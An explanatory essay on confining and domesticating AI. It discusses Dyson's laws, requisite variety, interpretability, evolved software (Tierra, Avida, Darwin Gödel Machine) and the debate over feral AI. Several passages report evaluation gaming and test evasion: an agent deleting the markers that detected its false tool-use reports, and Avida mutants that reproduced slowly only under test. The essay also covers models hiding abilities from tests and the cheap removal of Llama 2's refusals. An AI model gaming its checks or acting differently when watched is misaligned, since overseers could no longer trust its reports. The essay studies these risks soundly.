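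Dyson's argument about control depends only on a machine's instructions being built in, and a digital neural network comes close to meeting that condition. Its behavior depends on billions of weights that no programmer wrote by hand. His worry about machines without an editable program therefore does not depend on analog computing. But the keepers of a digital network can copy it exactly, pause it and run it again from the same point, which they could not do with a brain.

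Dyson also cited the mathematician John von Neumann for the idea that the brain uses the frequency of pulses and has no digital code. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann described the same mechanism but called it digital. A nerve that signals pressure might fire every 8 milliseconds (125 times per second) when the pressure is high and every 14 milliseconds (about 71 times per second) when it is lower. Each pulse either occurs or doesn't, so he considered the nerve a digital organ that counts. Counting to a million takes a million pulses, compared with about 20 digits in binary notation, but missing one pulse makes almost no difference. One wrong binary digit can ruin the number. Dyson was right that nervous systems tolerate errors well, but von Neumann did not think this made them analog.

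### Must a wall be as complex as the prisoner?

Dyson summarises his view in what he calls the three laws of artificial intelligence:

- Ashby's law: an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls.
- A law he credits to von Neumann: the simplest complete description of a complex system's behavior is the system itself.
- The third law: any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand.

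If all three were true without qualification, confinement would look hopeless, because a guard would have to be as complex as the AI and could never understand it.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) proved a narrower law than the one Dyson attributes to Ashby. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, called it the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of different states something can be in. He derived it from a game played on a table of letters with nine rows and three columns, in which no letter appears twice in the same column. Player D chooses a row, and player R, who has seen D's choice, then chooses a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome, and R wants as few different outcomes as possible.

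If R always chooses the same column, the nine rows produce nine outcomes. To get the same letter again after D moves to another row, R has to change columns, and after three rows R has no unused column left. Each outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, so R cannot get below 9/3 = 3 outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the rule becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

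In the game this is 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 3. D stands for whatever disturbs a system, such as cold draughts around a heated water bath, and R for whatever corrects it, such as a thermostat. Ashby pointed out that no invention could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how one can arrange a table.

The result assumes that no letter appears twice in a column, so every disturbance needs its own response. Ashby then relaxed this condition. If each letter appears k times in a column, the minimum falls by a further log k. When k = 9, all nine rows of a column have the same letter, so R can keep the outcome constant with a single move.

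In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this extra reduction buffering. They note that a stronger version of the law, which people often quote, "does not hold in general". It says the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. A bacterium can only vary how quickly it moves about at random, yet this is usually enough for it to find food and avoid poisons. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies Ashby's law to AI agents without the buffering term, and concludes that a regulator with fewer states than its environment cannot neutralise every disturbance. This conclusion follows only if each disturbance needs a different response.

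A wall works by buffering. Ashby compared a tortoise, whose shell reduces all kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch for and parry each thrust. Both regulate what reaches their vital organs, but only the fencer needs a variety of responses close to the opponent's variety of attacks. A wall can therefore be far simpler than the prisoner. For example, a program on a computer with no network connection can't send anything over the network, however intelligent it is.

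Problems start when the keepers want to use what the model produces. The bank engineer who reads a model's repairs is in the fencer's position, because a sabotaged repair may look like a good one. If the model can send only one of eight fixed codes, the engineer needs at most eight responses, however many weights the model has. But if it can send a page of free text, nobody could prepare a response to every possible page. The engineer could handle many messages at once by rejecting anything unusual, but would then lose useful repairs too.

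Ashby's law also gives no way to tell whether a particular wall is good enough. A shell doesn't protect a tortoise from an eagle that drops it on the rocks, and a capable AI system might look for an attack that the wall's designer never considered.

Hillis used the strong version of the law to argue that individuals cannot control corporations, nation states or superintelligences, because a person has fewer possible states than they do. Ashby had similarly claimed that Hitler's power to regulate Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power". This argument applies to someone who wants to regulate everything, but a ruler who cares about only a few outcomes needs less variety, and can hire police to supply more of it. Hillis accepted that people still influence corporations. The psychologist Alison Gopnik added that people had become healthier while corporations and nation states grew.

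Chin and colleagues treat requisite variety as one of four conditions for control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and subsystems whose goals align well enough with those of the whole. On this account, people keeping an AI in a box need enough variety in their responses to deal with whatever threatens their own goals, and can ignore anything else the AI does.

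### Is a complex system its own simplest description?

Von Neumann's own claim was more cautious than the law Dyson credits to him. He was considering how to describe what makes two shapes look alike. A triangle is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, gaps, or only a shaded interior, and including each of these makes the definition longer. He thought a description of visual likeness in general might fill thousands or millions of volumes. The simplest way to state it might then be to describe the connections in the visual part of the brain. He presented this as a possibility, and he still believed that people needed a new logical theory to understand such systems.

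Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a related result: any explanation simpler than the model it explains must be wrong about some inputs. He measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that does exactly what the model does, and treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would do exactly what the model does, so it could not be shorter than the model's shortest program.

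This confirms that simplifying an explanation makes it less accurate, but a system can be much larger than its shortest complete description. A program of a few lines can print a million digits of pi, although the digits look random to anyone who doesn't know where they came from. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. The bank might need to know only what its model does with customers' account numbers. It would still have to choose the range well, because an explanation that is right about ordinary requests could be wrong about the rare one that causes a theft.

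### Can people understand what they build?

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a plausible counterexample to the half of the third law that concerns simple systems. It examined about 200 million positions per second, and its makers understood how it chose its moves, even though they could not have predicted them all. A defender of the law could deny that Deep Blue was intelligent. But if the reason is that people understood it, the law is true by definition and we learn nothing about machines from it.

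Dyson noticed that the other half of the law might reassure people who think that nobody can build an intelligent machine before understanding intelligence. But he pointed out a loophole, that people can build something without understanding it. This has proved true of modern AI. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that people specify how neural networks learn but not what they learn. Dyson also concluded that no amount of supervision by programmers can close the loophole, that provably good AI is a myth, and that people's relationship with true AI will always depend on faith. These conclusions hold only if such systems remain impossible to understand after people have built them.

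The third law is already false if partial understanding counts. Barez and colleagues survey mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes internally. Researchers have learned how small networks do certain kinds of arithmetic. By mid-2024 they were also extracting "features", patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to a concept such as a breed of dog, from models with billions of weights. They often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the first one's internal activity with only a few of its own elements active at a time. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's answers change.

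The claim holds up better if understanding means a complete account. Barez and colleagues say that translating a network's activity into human concepts always loses information, and that nobody knows how much. One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of processor time on a model with nine billion weights, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical for the largest models. Two different explanations may also fit the same behavior. And because the sparse autoencoder is a substitute for the original network, finding no mechanism for deception in it does not show that the original has none.

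Dyson's choice between faith and proof leaves out ordinary evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, relying on its effects on their patients. Tests and partial explanations can support similar confidence in an AI system. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike aspirin, might change its behavior when somebody is testing it.

### The machine that hides its intelligence

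In his talk, Dyson suggested that an intelligent machine might hide its intelligence. He thought Turing's test was backwards, and that the real test is whether a machine is "intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence". He introduced the idea with a story about a mathematician who had used game theory to prove that, if God exists, God does better by staying hidden.

This does not work as a test, because a machine with no intelligence, such as a toaster, would pass it. It would look the same as a machine that hides its intelligence perfectly, so no observation can make one more likely than the other. Dyson more or less conceded this by calling his belief in AI a matter of faith. When the art historian Caroline Jones asked whether he meant faith that AI would be benign, he said no, and that he was even more suspicious than Wiener. He added that a lack of proof does not prove that something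 doesn't exist, which is true, but applies equally to anything else that lacks proof.

Researchers can investigate a narrower version of the idea by asking whether a particular system is hiding a particular ability from a particular test. They can change the test, offer the system a reason to do better, or examine its internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe models with deceptive behavior that standard tests had missed but researchers detected from the models' internal activity. Those researchers had the advantage of already knowing that the deception had been deliberately planted. Barez and colleagues also warn that sufficiently capable models may learn to organise their computations in ways that resist this kind of analysis.

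A machine that hid its intelligence forever could never use it in any way people might notice. Guards have more reason to worry about a system that hides an ability only until its tests are over. They have a chance of catching such a system if they keep testing it after they start relying on it.

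## What has happened when programs were left to evolve?

Dyson used the word "evolves" loosely, but some researchers have tried to evolve software literally. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran an experiment in which numbers copied themselves in the memory of von Neumann's computer at Princeton. Later experiments, which used working programs, are a better test of whether intelligence could arise in software that nobody directs.

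Evolution needs copying, variation and selection. In a computer, a program copies itself or another program copies it, some of the copies contain errors, and the versions that leave more copies become more common. Engineers usually control the selection. They write a fitness function, a rule that scores each candidate, and the computer copies the high scorers and deletes the rest, much as a farmer breeds cattle. In a few experiments, nobody scores the programs. They compete for memory and processor time, and the versions that copy themselves most successfully fill the machine. These experiments come closest to what Dyson meant by "wild".

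### Tierra and its parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the best-known experiment in which programs evolved without being scored. Thomas Ray, an ecologist who studied tropical forests, wanted to start evolution in a computer and see what it produced. In November 1988, a student's self-copying program had disrupted much of the early internet. When Ray visited Los Alamos about a year later, the researchers Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he run his programs on a virtual computer, one that exists only as a simulation inside a real one. Ray called his version Tierra. It served as a sandbox, because outside the simulation its programs are only data, no more dangerous than a text file.

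Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. He put in one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. It could only measure itself, reserve a block of memory and copy itself into that block. The programs took turns on the processor. Any program could read or run another's instructions but could not write over its memory. When the soup was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began to remove programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Tierra flipped one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so three to eight of every hundred copies of the ancestor contained a copying error.

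Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and Ray traced one to a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. The flip turned the first marker into the second, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. The copy had no copying routine, so it could reproduce only by searching memory for the pattern 1100 and running a neighbor's routine. It could outcompete its neighbors because it was shorter.

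The numbers of hosts and parasites then rose and fell in cycles, because parasites could not reproduce when hosts became scarce. In some runs, 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted the parasites, and then 51-instruction parasites evolved that got around the resistance. Other programs used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Ray had designed none of these strategies, and he argued that selecting programs by a programmer's score could never be as creative, because the programmer has to think of the goal beforehand.

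But the programs evolved only ways to copy themselves or to exploit another program's copying. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Ray also found programs that used loop unrolling, a trick human programmers use to do more work on each pass through a loop.

In longer runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, the programs stayed near their original size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then grew to between 400 and 800 instructions long within another million or two executed instructions, and remained in that range. Two populations died out soon after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions long. Ray suspected that copying errors were the cause. At his settings, copying a program of 1,000 instructions flips between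 0.4 and 1 bits on average, so many of its offspring differ from it, usually for the worse.

### A nature reserve on the internet

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, explained why Tierra's programs had not become more complex. On a single computer, nothing could beat a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly, since anything more elaborate took longer to copy. To create a world where fast copying was not enough, he proposed running Tierra on the spare processor time of thousands of computers on the internet. Spare time varies by machine and by hour, so a program that could sense this and move between machines might follow the night around the planet, using computers while their owners slept. Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago that produced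 many of the major groups of animals.

Ray used the words "wild" and "domesticate" 24 years before Dyson's talk, but he saw wild software as a source of products. Digital naturalists would watch the reserve and capture promising programs. Companies would then breed them, "neuter" them so that they could not reproduce, and sell them. He argued that somebody who had seen only algae could neither imagine corn nor breed algae into it, so people should let evolution produce new kinds of software and then look for uses. Buyers could judge a program by its behavior, as they do a guard dog, without examining its inner workings, though Ray accepted that this would not be good enough for accounting.

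Under the proposal, the programs would run in a box with no direct access to the real network. Simulation software that did not evolve would carry every message. Ray compared this to email, which lets people nobody controls send each other harmless data. The comparison is weaker now that criminals use email to spread malicious software and deceive people. Ray also promised hard limits on how much each program could send, and Sun Microsystems hired a security expert to review the project.

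In December 1996 Ray's team ran a trial on about 140 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. Their new ancestor program had two parts, one that copied the program and one that compared other machines and chose where to send the offspring. The part that compared machines soon degenerated and later disappeared. Programs that sent their offspring to random machines did well enough and had less to copy. A run in November had ended the same way, but the team had blamed faulty data about the machines and fixed the data before the December trial. Ray considered both results negative.

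In February 1997 somebody complained that the experiment was flooding the network, and the team went back to local tests. They traced some of the traffic to an instruction that requested status information from other machines. Mutant programs ran it far too often, and a software fault made the problem worse. No program had left the virtual computer. The excess traffic went through a channel the designers had provided, and they removed the instruction.

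*Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) reported more varied results. The starting program grew into ten "cells" that ran in parallel, two for reproduction and eight for sensing, and its descendants evolved various ways to find processor time. But people had designed the ten cells, and the digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion that Ray hoped for did not happen.

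### Avida, where some calculations pay

In *Evolution of differentiated expression patterns in digital organisms* (2000), Charles Ofria used Avida, another software package that evolves self-copying programs. In the best-known Avida experiment, Richard Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues studied how evolution could produce a complex ability that is useless until all its parts are in place. They published it in 2003 as *The evolutionary origin of complex features*.

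Lenski and his colleagues chose a calculation called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and marks the places where they agree. Avida's programs had to build it from a single logical operation, NAND, used at least five times. The ancestor could copy itself but could not calculate anything. They gave extra processor time to programs that performed any of nine logical functions, including EQU. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never appeared in another 50 populations where they rewarded only EQU.

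Avida therefore shows that blind variation can build something complex if simpler steps along the way are also useful. The result depended heavily on the experimenters, who rewarded those simpler steps. Once a program could perform all nine functions, it got no reward for any further calculation.

### Meeting the letter of a goal

People who set the goal have a different problem. Programs evolve to satisfy the goal as written, which may not be what people intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects such cases from researchers' own accounts. In one, a researcher scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved, expecting them to evolve walking, but some grew tall and gained speed by falling over. In another, a system evolving a repair for a faulty sorting program produced one that returned an empty list, which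 passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

A case from Ofria's work with Avida is more relevant to keeping a program in a box. He wanted to prevent mutations from speeding up reproduction, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction eventually sped up anyway. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and some mutants copied themselves quickly only when they received the main environment's inputs, so they passed the test and then took over the population.

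Ofria then gave the test the same inputs as the main environment. Mutants appeared that randomly performed the speed-raising calculations only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by measuring how fast the programs reproduced in the main environment and removing the fast ones there. The programs had no understanding of tests or guards. Selection alone can produce behavior that looks like hiding an ability whenever it depends on a test that differs from ordinary use.

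Evolved hardware has also used a channel that its makers had not noticed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that generated a regular signal. One successful circuit worked as a radio instead of generating its own signal. Its wiring acted as an aerial and picked up a signal from nearby computers.

These anecdotes cannot show how often such things happen, because researchers remember and report the strange ones. But they come from many laboratories and involve very simple programs, which suggests that the problem does not depend on intelligence.

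### When a language model proposes the changes

Random changes ruin most computer programs. A language model can propose changes that usually leave the program able to run and sometimes improve it, which makes evolutionary search much more efficient. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works this way. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores candidates. Gemini models rewrite parts of the starting program, the evaluator scores the results, and the system bases further rewrites on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

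The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues also presented in 2025, applies the method to the agent that does the rewriting. It starts with an agent that uses a language model to fix software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming problems. Working versions go into an archive, from which the system chooses parents for later rounds. After 80 rounds, the score on one set of real software faults had risen from 20 to 50 percent. The language model's weights stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from changes to the agent's code.

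People set the selection criterion in both systems. AlphaEvolve's users write the evaluator, and Zhang's team chose the programming tests. The main safeguards were ordinary engineering. When AlphaEvolve rewrote a circuit, DeepMind required the new version to pass checks that it still computed the same thing. Zhang's team ran its agents in sandboxes with time limits and recorded every version's ancestry.

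The criterion can still be a bad one. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes what happened when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were scored on "hallucinated tool use", which is when an agent reports using a tool that it never ran. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the false reports. This resembles the earlier example of the empty sorted list, except that here the agent altered the means of measurement.

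Researchers extended these methods in 2026. Lo and Zhao cite AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests its own code, and a system that improves several agents together. They also see a resemblance to evolution in OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents tried different approaches and built on promising results for 88 hours, then spent 17 hours putting the solution into a form a proof-checking program could verify. A proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

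### How much faster is directed evolution?

Lo and Zhao also built a mathematical model to compare natural selection with evolution that the evolving agents partly steer. In each generation, every individual chooses between two actions. The first succeeds with probability p and otherwise the second does, and anyone who chose the wrong one leaves no offspring. A lineage whose members all make the same choice will eventually die out. The fastest-growing lineage is one where the share f that chooses the first action equals p. Any other share reduces its growth, measured as a logarithm, by an average per generation of:

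p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behavior. The rest lose about 0.08, or roughly 8 percent of their growth each generation. Lo and Zhao calculated how long the population takes to reduce its loss to 1 percent of that:

- Under Darwinian evolution, behavior never changes within a lineage, and the population has to wait for the rare lineage to take over. This takes about 145 generations.
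- Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and pass on what they have learned. If they close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, they need about 22.
- Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate variants of their own behavior and keep the best. One variant per generation reduces the time to 6.2 generations, and ten reduce it to 3.9.

The size of these advantages depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that every variant moves toward the right answer and that an outside evaluator always picks the closest one, but real changes to software often make it worse. If learning closed less than about 8 percent of the gap per generation, Darwinian evolution would instead be faster than Lamarckian in the long run. The model also has no mutation, so its Darwinian population can't produce any behavior it didn't start with.

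The result about wrong targets is more useful. If the evaluator's target is a value other than p, the agents approach it as quickly as they would approach p, and more variants get them there sooner. By the evaluator's measure, they are improving. Natural selection can still correct the population, but only if some lineage already has the right behavior, and the correction is slow when the error is small. If the target is 0.58 and the right value is 0.60, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that the remaining loss halves about every 420 generations. A laboratory that relies on its own evaluator may not have even this slow correction, so Lo and Zhao want independent evaluation and people who can reject a change.

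### Worms in the wild

All of these experiments had owners who could stop them. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without permission, have been far less confined. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-propagating software. He argues that they have not taken over the internet, despite being loose since the 1980s with billions of machines to attack, because an entire industry hunts them.

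Worms have been good at copying themselves. By a common estimate, the 1988 worm reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. In 2003 a worm called Slammer, only 376 bytes long, infected most of the world's vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines and was still on some of them years later.

Ray wrote in 1991 that worms copy themselves but, fortunately, do not evolve. That is closer to the truth than Boudry's claim that they constantly mutate. Some viruses scramble their code with each copy to avoid detection, but the scrambled code still does the same thing. New abilities have come mainly from people who wrote new versions. Ray also pointed out that a random change to the machine code of a real computer almost always breaks the program.

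We can therefore learn little from worms about what evolution would do on the open internet, because they have hardly evolved there. But they show that decades of copying in the wild are not enough to produce intelligence. They are weaker evidence that defenders could contain an intelligent program, because a worm cannot devise a new attack when its old one stops working.

### Why did open-ended growth stall?

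Undirected evolution has not produced anything like general intelligence in software. Tierra's programs only became better at copying themselves and at exploiting each other. We can't rule it out, though, because undirected evolution did produce human beings. That took billions of years, and biologists estimate that the Earth holds about 10^30 bacteria and similar cells at any one time, while Tierra's soup held a few hundred programs of the ancestor's size.

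More computing power might not be enough, however. Ray's explanation was that his programs had nothing to gain from complexity, and the Avida results support him, since complex functions evolved there when simpler ones were rewarded. The network trial tested his remedy directly by giving programs a larger, more varied world and a sensing system to exploit it, but the remedy failed and the programs lost the sensing system. A varied world rewards intelligence only if it is also predictable enough for intelligence to help, and Ray suspected that this one was not. Spare processor time on some machines may have been too erratic to predict, in which case random travel was the best strategy.

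Fragile code was another obstacle. Ray gave Tierra only 32 instructions so that more mutations would leave a working program, but some of his later instruction sets hardly evolved at all, and he admitted that nobody had a theory of which ones would evolve. Copying errors also limited how long a program could grow. Language models largely remove this obstacle, because they can change a long program without breaking it.

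These systems have not solved the problem of what to select for. Tierra's parasites briefly created new problems for their hosts without human help, but the programs still competed only to copy themselves. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced useful programs because people chose the problems and the scores, and the language models they relied on had been trained on human writing. Their success is evidence that breeding programs toward goals people choose can work well, but not that AI would evolve without that guidance.

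## Are commercial AI models domesticated, or only packaged?

Companies that sell AI models choose which versions to keep, much as those experimenters did, but no single company controls which models spread, because customers, rivals and governments also influence that. Since 2023, AI researchers, biologists and philosophers have argued about whether this is more like breeding dogs or the natural selection that produced wolves. Dyson called AI "domesticated" if people made it to sell, but in the later debate, whether AI counts as domesticated depends on who controls its copying.

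### Does competition favour selfish machines?

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applied to AI three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population, living or not, if:

- its members differ from one another;
- some kinds survive and reproduce more than others because of those differences;
- offspring tend to inherit the characteristics that made their parents successful.

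AI models appear to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build many different models, customers and developers favor the ones that work best, and each new version keeps much of what made the last one succeed. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

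He illustrates this with a careful company that tells its agent not to break the law and a less careful one that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus commit crimes that go undetected, so it does better whenever such a crime would be profitable. Its owner grows, and rivals copy what works. Nobody in the example intends to build a criminal agent, and the careful company can't prevent the outcome by building a good one. As the agents prove reliable, people check them less. Eventually agents design their own successors, and a generation takes minutes instead of decades.

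The story depends on the crimes being profitable after fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Hendrycks accepts this, and proposes changing what is profitable through regulation, limits on what agents may do and careful design of their motives. His argument is therefore a prediction about competition under weak rules, though he doesn't specify how weak the rules have to be.

### Selection by people who can see ahead

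In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think much follows from this. They point out that dogs meet the conditions too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders of many kinds of dog selected for meekness and obedience, and dogs that attacked people were often killed or kept from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves between two meanings of "natural selection". His case that AI qualifies relies on Lewontin's broad meaning, which includes breeding, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from blind selection in nature.

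To explain the difference, they use a framework called Darwinian spaces, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Instead of asking whether a population evolves by natural selection, yes or no, Godfrey-Smith places it on several scales and asks how closely it resembles the standard biological cases. On most of these scales, commercial AI is a long way from a population of wild animals:

- **Copying errors.** A computer normally copies a file of weights exactly, so new variants come mainly from engineers and not from errors.
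- **Lines of descent.** An animal inherits from one or two parents. AI companies borrow ideas from all their competitors, so a new model has no clear family tree.
- **Size of steps.** Animals mostly change by small genetic steps, while engineers can replace a whole design at once.
- **Reasons for success.** Selection has more to work with when individuals succeed because of their own characteristics. A mediocre model may spread because its maker also sells the phones it runs on.

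Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to one further scale, how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct it by designing the variants or by choosing among them. Choosing matters more, because people with foresight could pick the obedient variants even if all the variation were random.

Boudry and Friederich take their test of domestication from biology, where the usual criterion is human control of reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists consider cats only partly domesticated. An animal population that escapes human control and breeds on its own has gone feral. By this test, AI models were clearly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

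A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, and they would count as domesticated, as fighting dogs do, as long as the army controlled their reproduction.

Biologists have not settled on this definition. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) found in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and they object to treating human control as the essence of domestication. Another possible test is whether a population depends on surroundings that people create. By that standard, even a program copying itself across stolen servers would be domestic, because it would need electricity and processors that people supply. Control of reproduction is a better test for questions of confinement, because it identifies who could stop the copying.

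One obvious weakness of the comparison with dogs is that an advanced AI system, unlike a dog, might work out which traits its designers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would pretend only if it already had selfish goals, so the objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

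This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it should not reassure the people guarding the system much, because a hidden motive is dangerous wherever it came from. The answer also does not cover evasion without a motive. In Ofria's Avida experiments, simple programs evolved to reproduce slowly in his test environment and quickly outside it, although they had no goals to conceal. However, those programs could copy themselves in the main environment, which a commercial model normally cannot do.

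### What comes in the package

When a company sells access to a model, the customer gets a product with several layers of control, and only some of them are in the model itself.

After the first stage of training, a model will continue an insult as readily as a recipe. In post-training, the company trains it on examples of good answers, has people or other models rate its new answers, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Most of the model's politeness comes from this stage, as does its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Developers usually compare several versions and keep the one they prefer, which is close to breeding animals for temperament. Post-training also resembles teaching a single animal, except that every copy of the model has the same training.

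In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry thinks the market pushes this process in a reassuring direction. Companies, customers and regulators all want helpful, obedient systems, and when a model behaves badly, its developers retrain it and select against the behavior in later releases. He also notes that this pressure can make models flatter their users. Flattery is a more serious problem than it may seem, because here selecting for answers that people like has produced something other than good service.

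The next layer is the hosted service. The weights stay on computers the company controls, and customers send requests and get back answers. The company can filter both, keep records, limit how much each customer uses, close accounts, and replace or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Usage rules are a further layer. They forbid, for example, fraud or attacks on other people's computers, and the company can enforce them because it can see at least some of what customers do.

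Publishing the weights removes the hosted layer. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model without filters or records, and the publisher can't recall downloaded copies. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the publisher will rarely know about a violation. Post-training survives because it is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train them further, and this can undo post-training far more cheaply than anyone could undo the breeding of a domestic animal. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals from the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

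The commercial model is both domesticated and packaged. People control its reproduction and have shaped its behavior, but much of the control over a hosted model is outside its weights, and the part inside them is easy to change.

### Could AI slip from its breeders' control?

In April 2026, three scientists argued in the PNAS paper *Evolvable AI* that breeding may not remain under control for long. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of complex cells. Their paper concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment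 and human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich had already made nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the two groups disagree about how stable the breeder scenario is.

They object to the comparison with farm animals mainly because people select for different traits in AI. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which a system would use to deceive people or escape their control. Thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selecting AI for intelligence is likely to do the opposite, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI could also be dangerous without human-level intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the behavior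 of mammals.

They also object that "domestication" suggests a central breeder. Once weights are public, copying and modifying a model is cheap, and companies, hobbyists and criminals select for different traits. A laboratory may select for docility, but a social media platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and an attacker may favour versions that get past filters. Müller and colleagues compare this to an ecosystem rather than a farm.

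Finally, imperfect control can be self-defeating. A measure that stops most self-copying programs would leave the rest to multiply, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria to multiply. Müller and colleagues therefore want rules that restrict replication and treat modified versions of models as genetic material. Their institute's announcement goes further, saying people must keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. Nobody can provide such control for models whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded, so in practice the proposal could apply only to future models or to systems that copy themselves.

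Boudry accepted that self-copying AI in the wild would be dangerous, but denied that current methods were close to producing it. He published a short version of his reply in PNAS in July 2026 as *Domesticated, not feral*. He cites chess programs as a counterexample to the point about intelligence, since people have improved them for decades without making them harder to control. This is good evidence that skill does not automatically lead a program to try to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent with a command line can do many things its owner didn't intend.

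He answers the objection about open weights by pointing out that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central breeding program either. Thousands of people made their own choices, often without thinking about heredity, and they produced many kinds of dog rather than one vicious kind. If people want different things from AI, it is less likely that all AI will evolve toward selfishness. If a criminal modifies a model to attack computers, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

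That last point is correct, but it supports Boudry's case less than he suggests. An attack is no less harmful to its victim because a person bred the program. Having many independent breeders may well prevent all AI from turning out the same, but it also makes it much harder to ensure that nobody breeds something dangerous.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. As systems become more complex, people can evaluate them only by their behavior, and such tests are bad at finding very rare catastrophic failures. They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. With so much at stake, they argue, governments should base their actions on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

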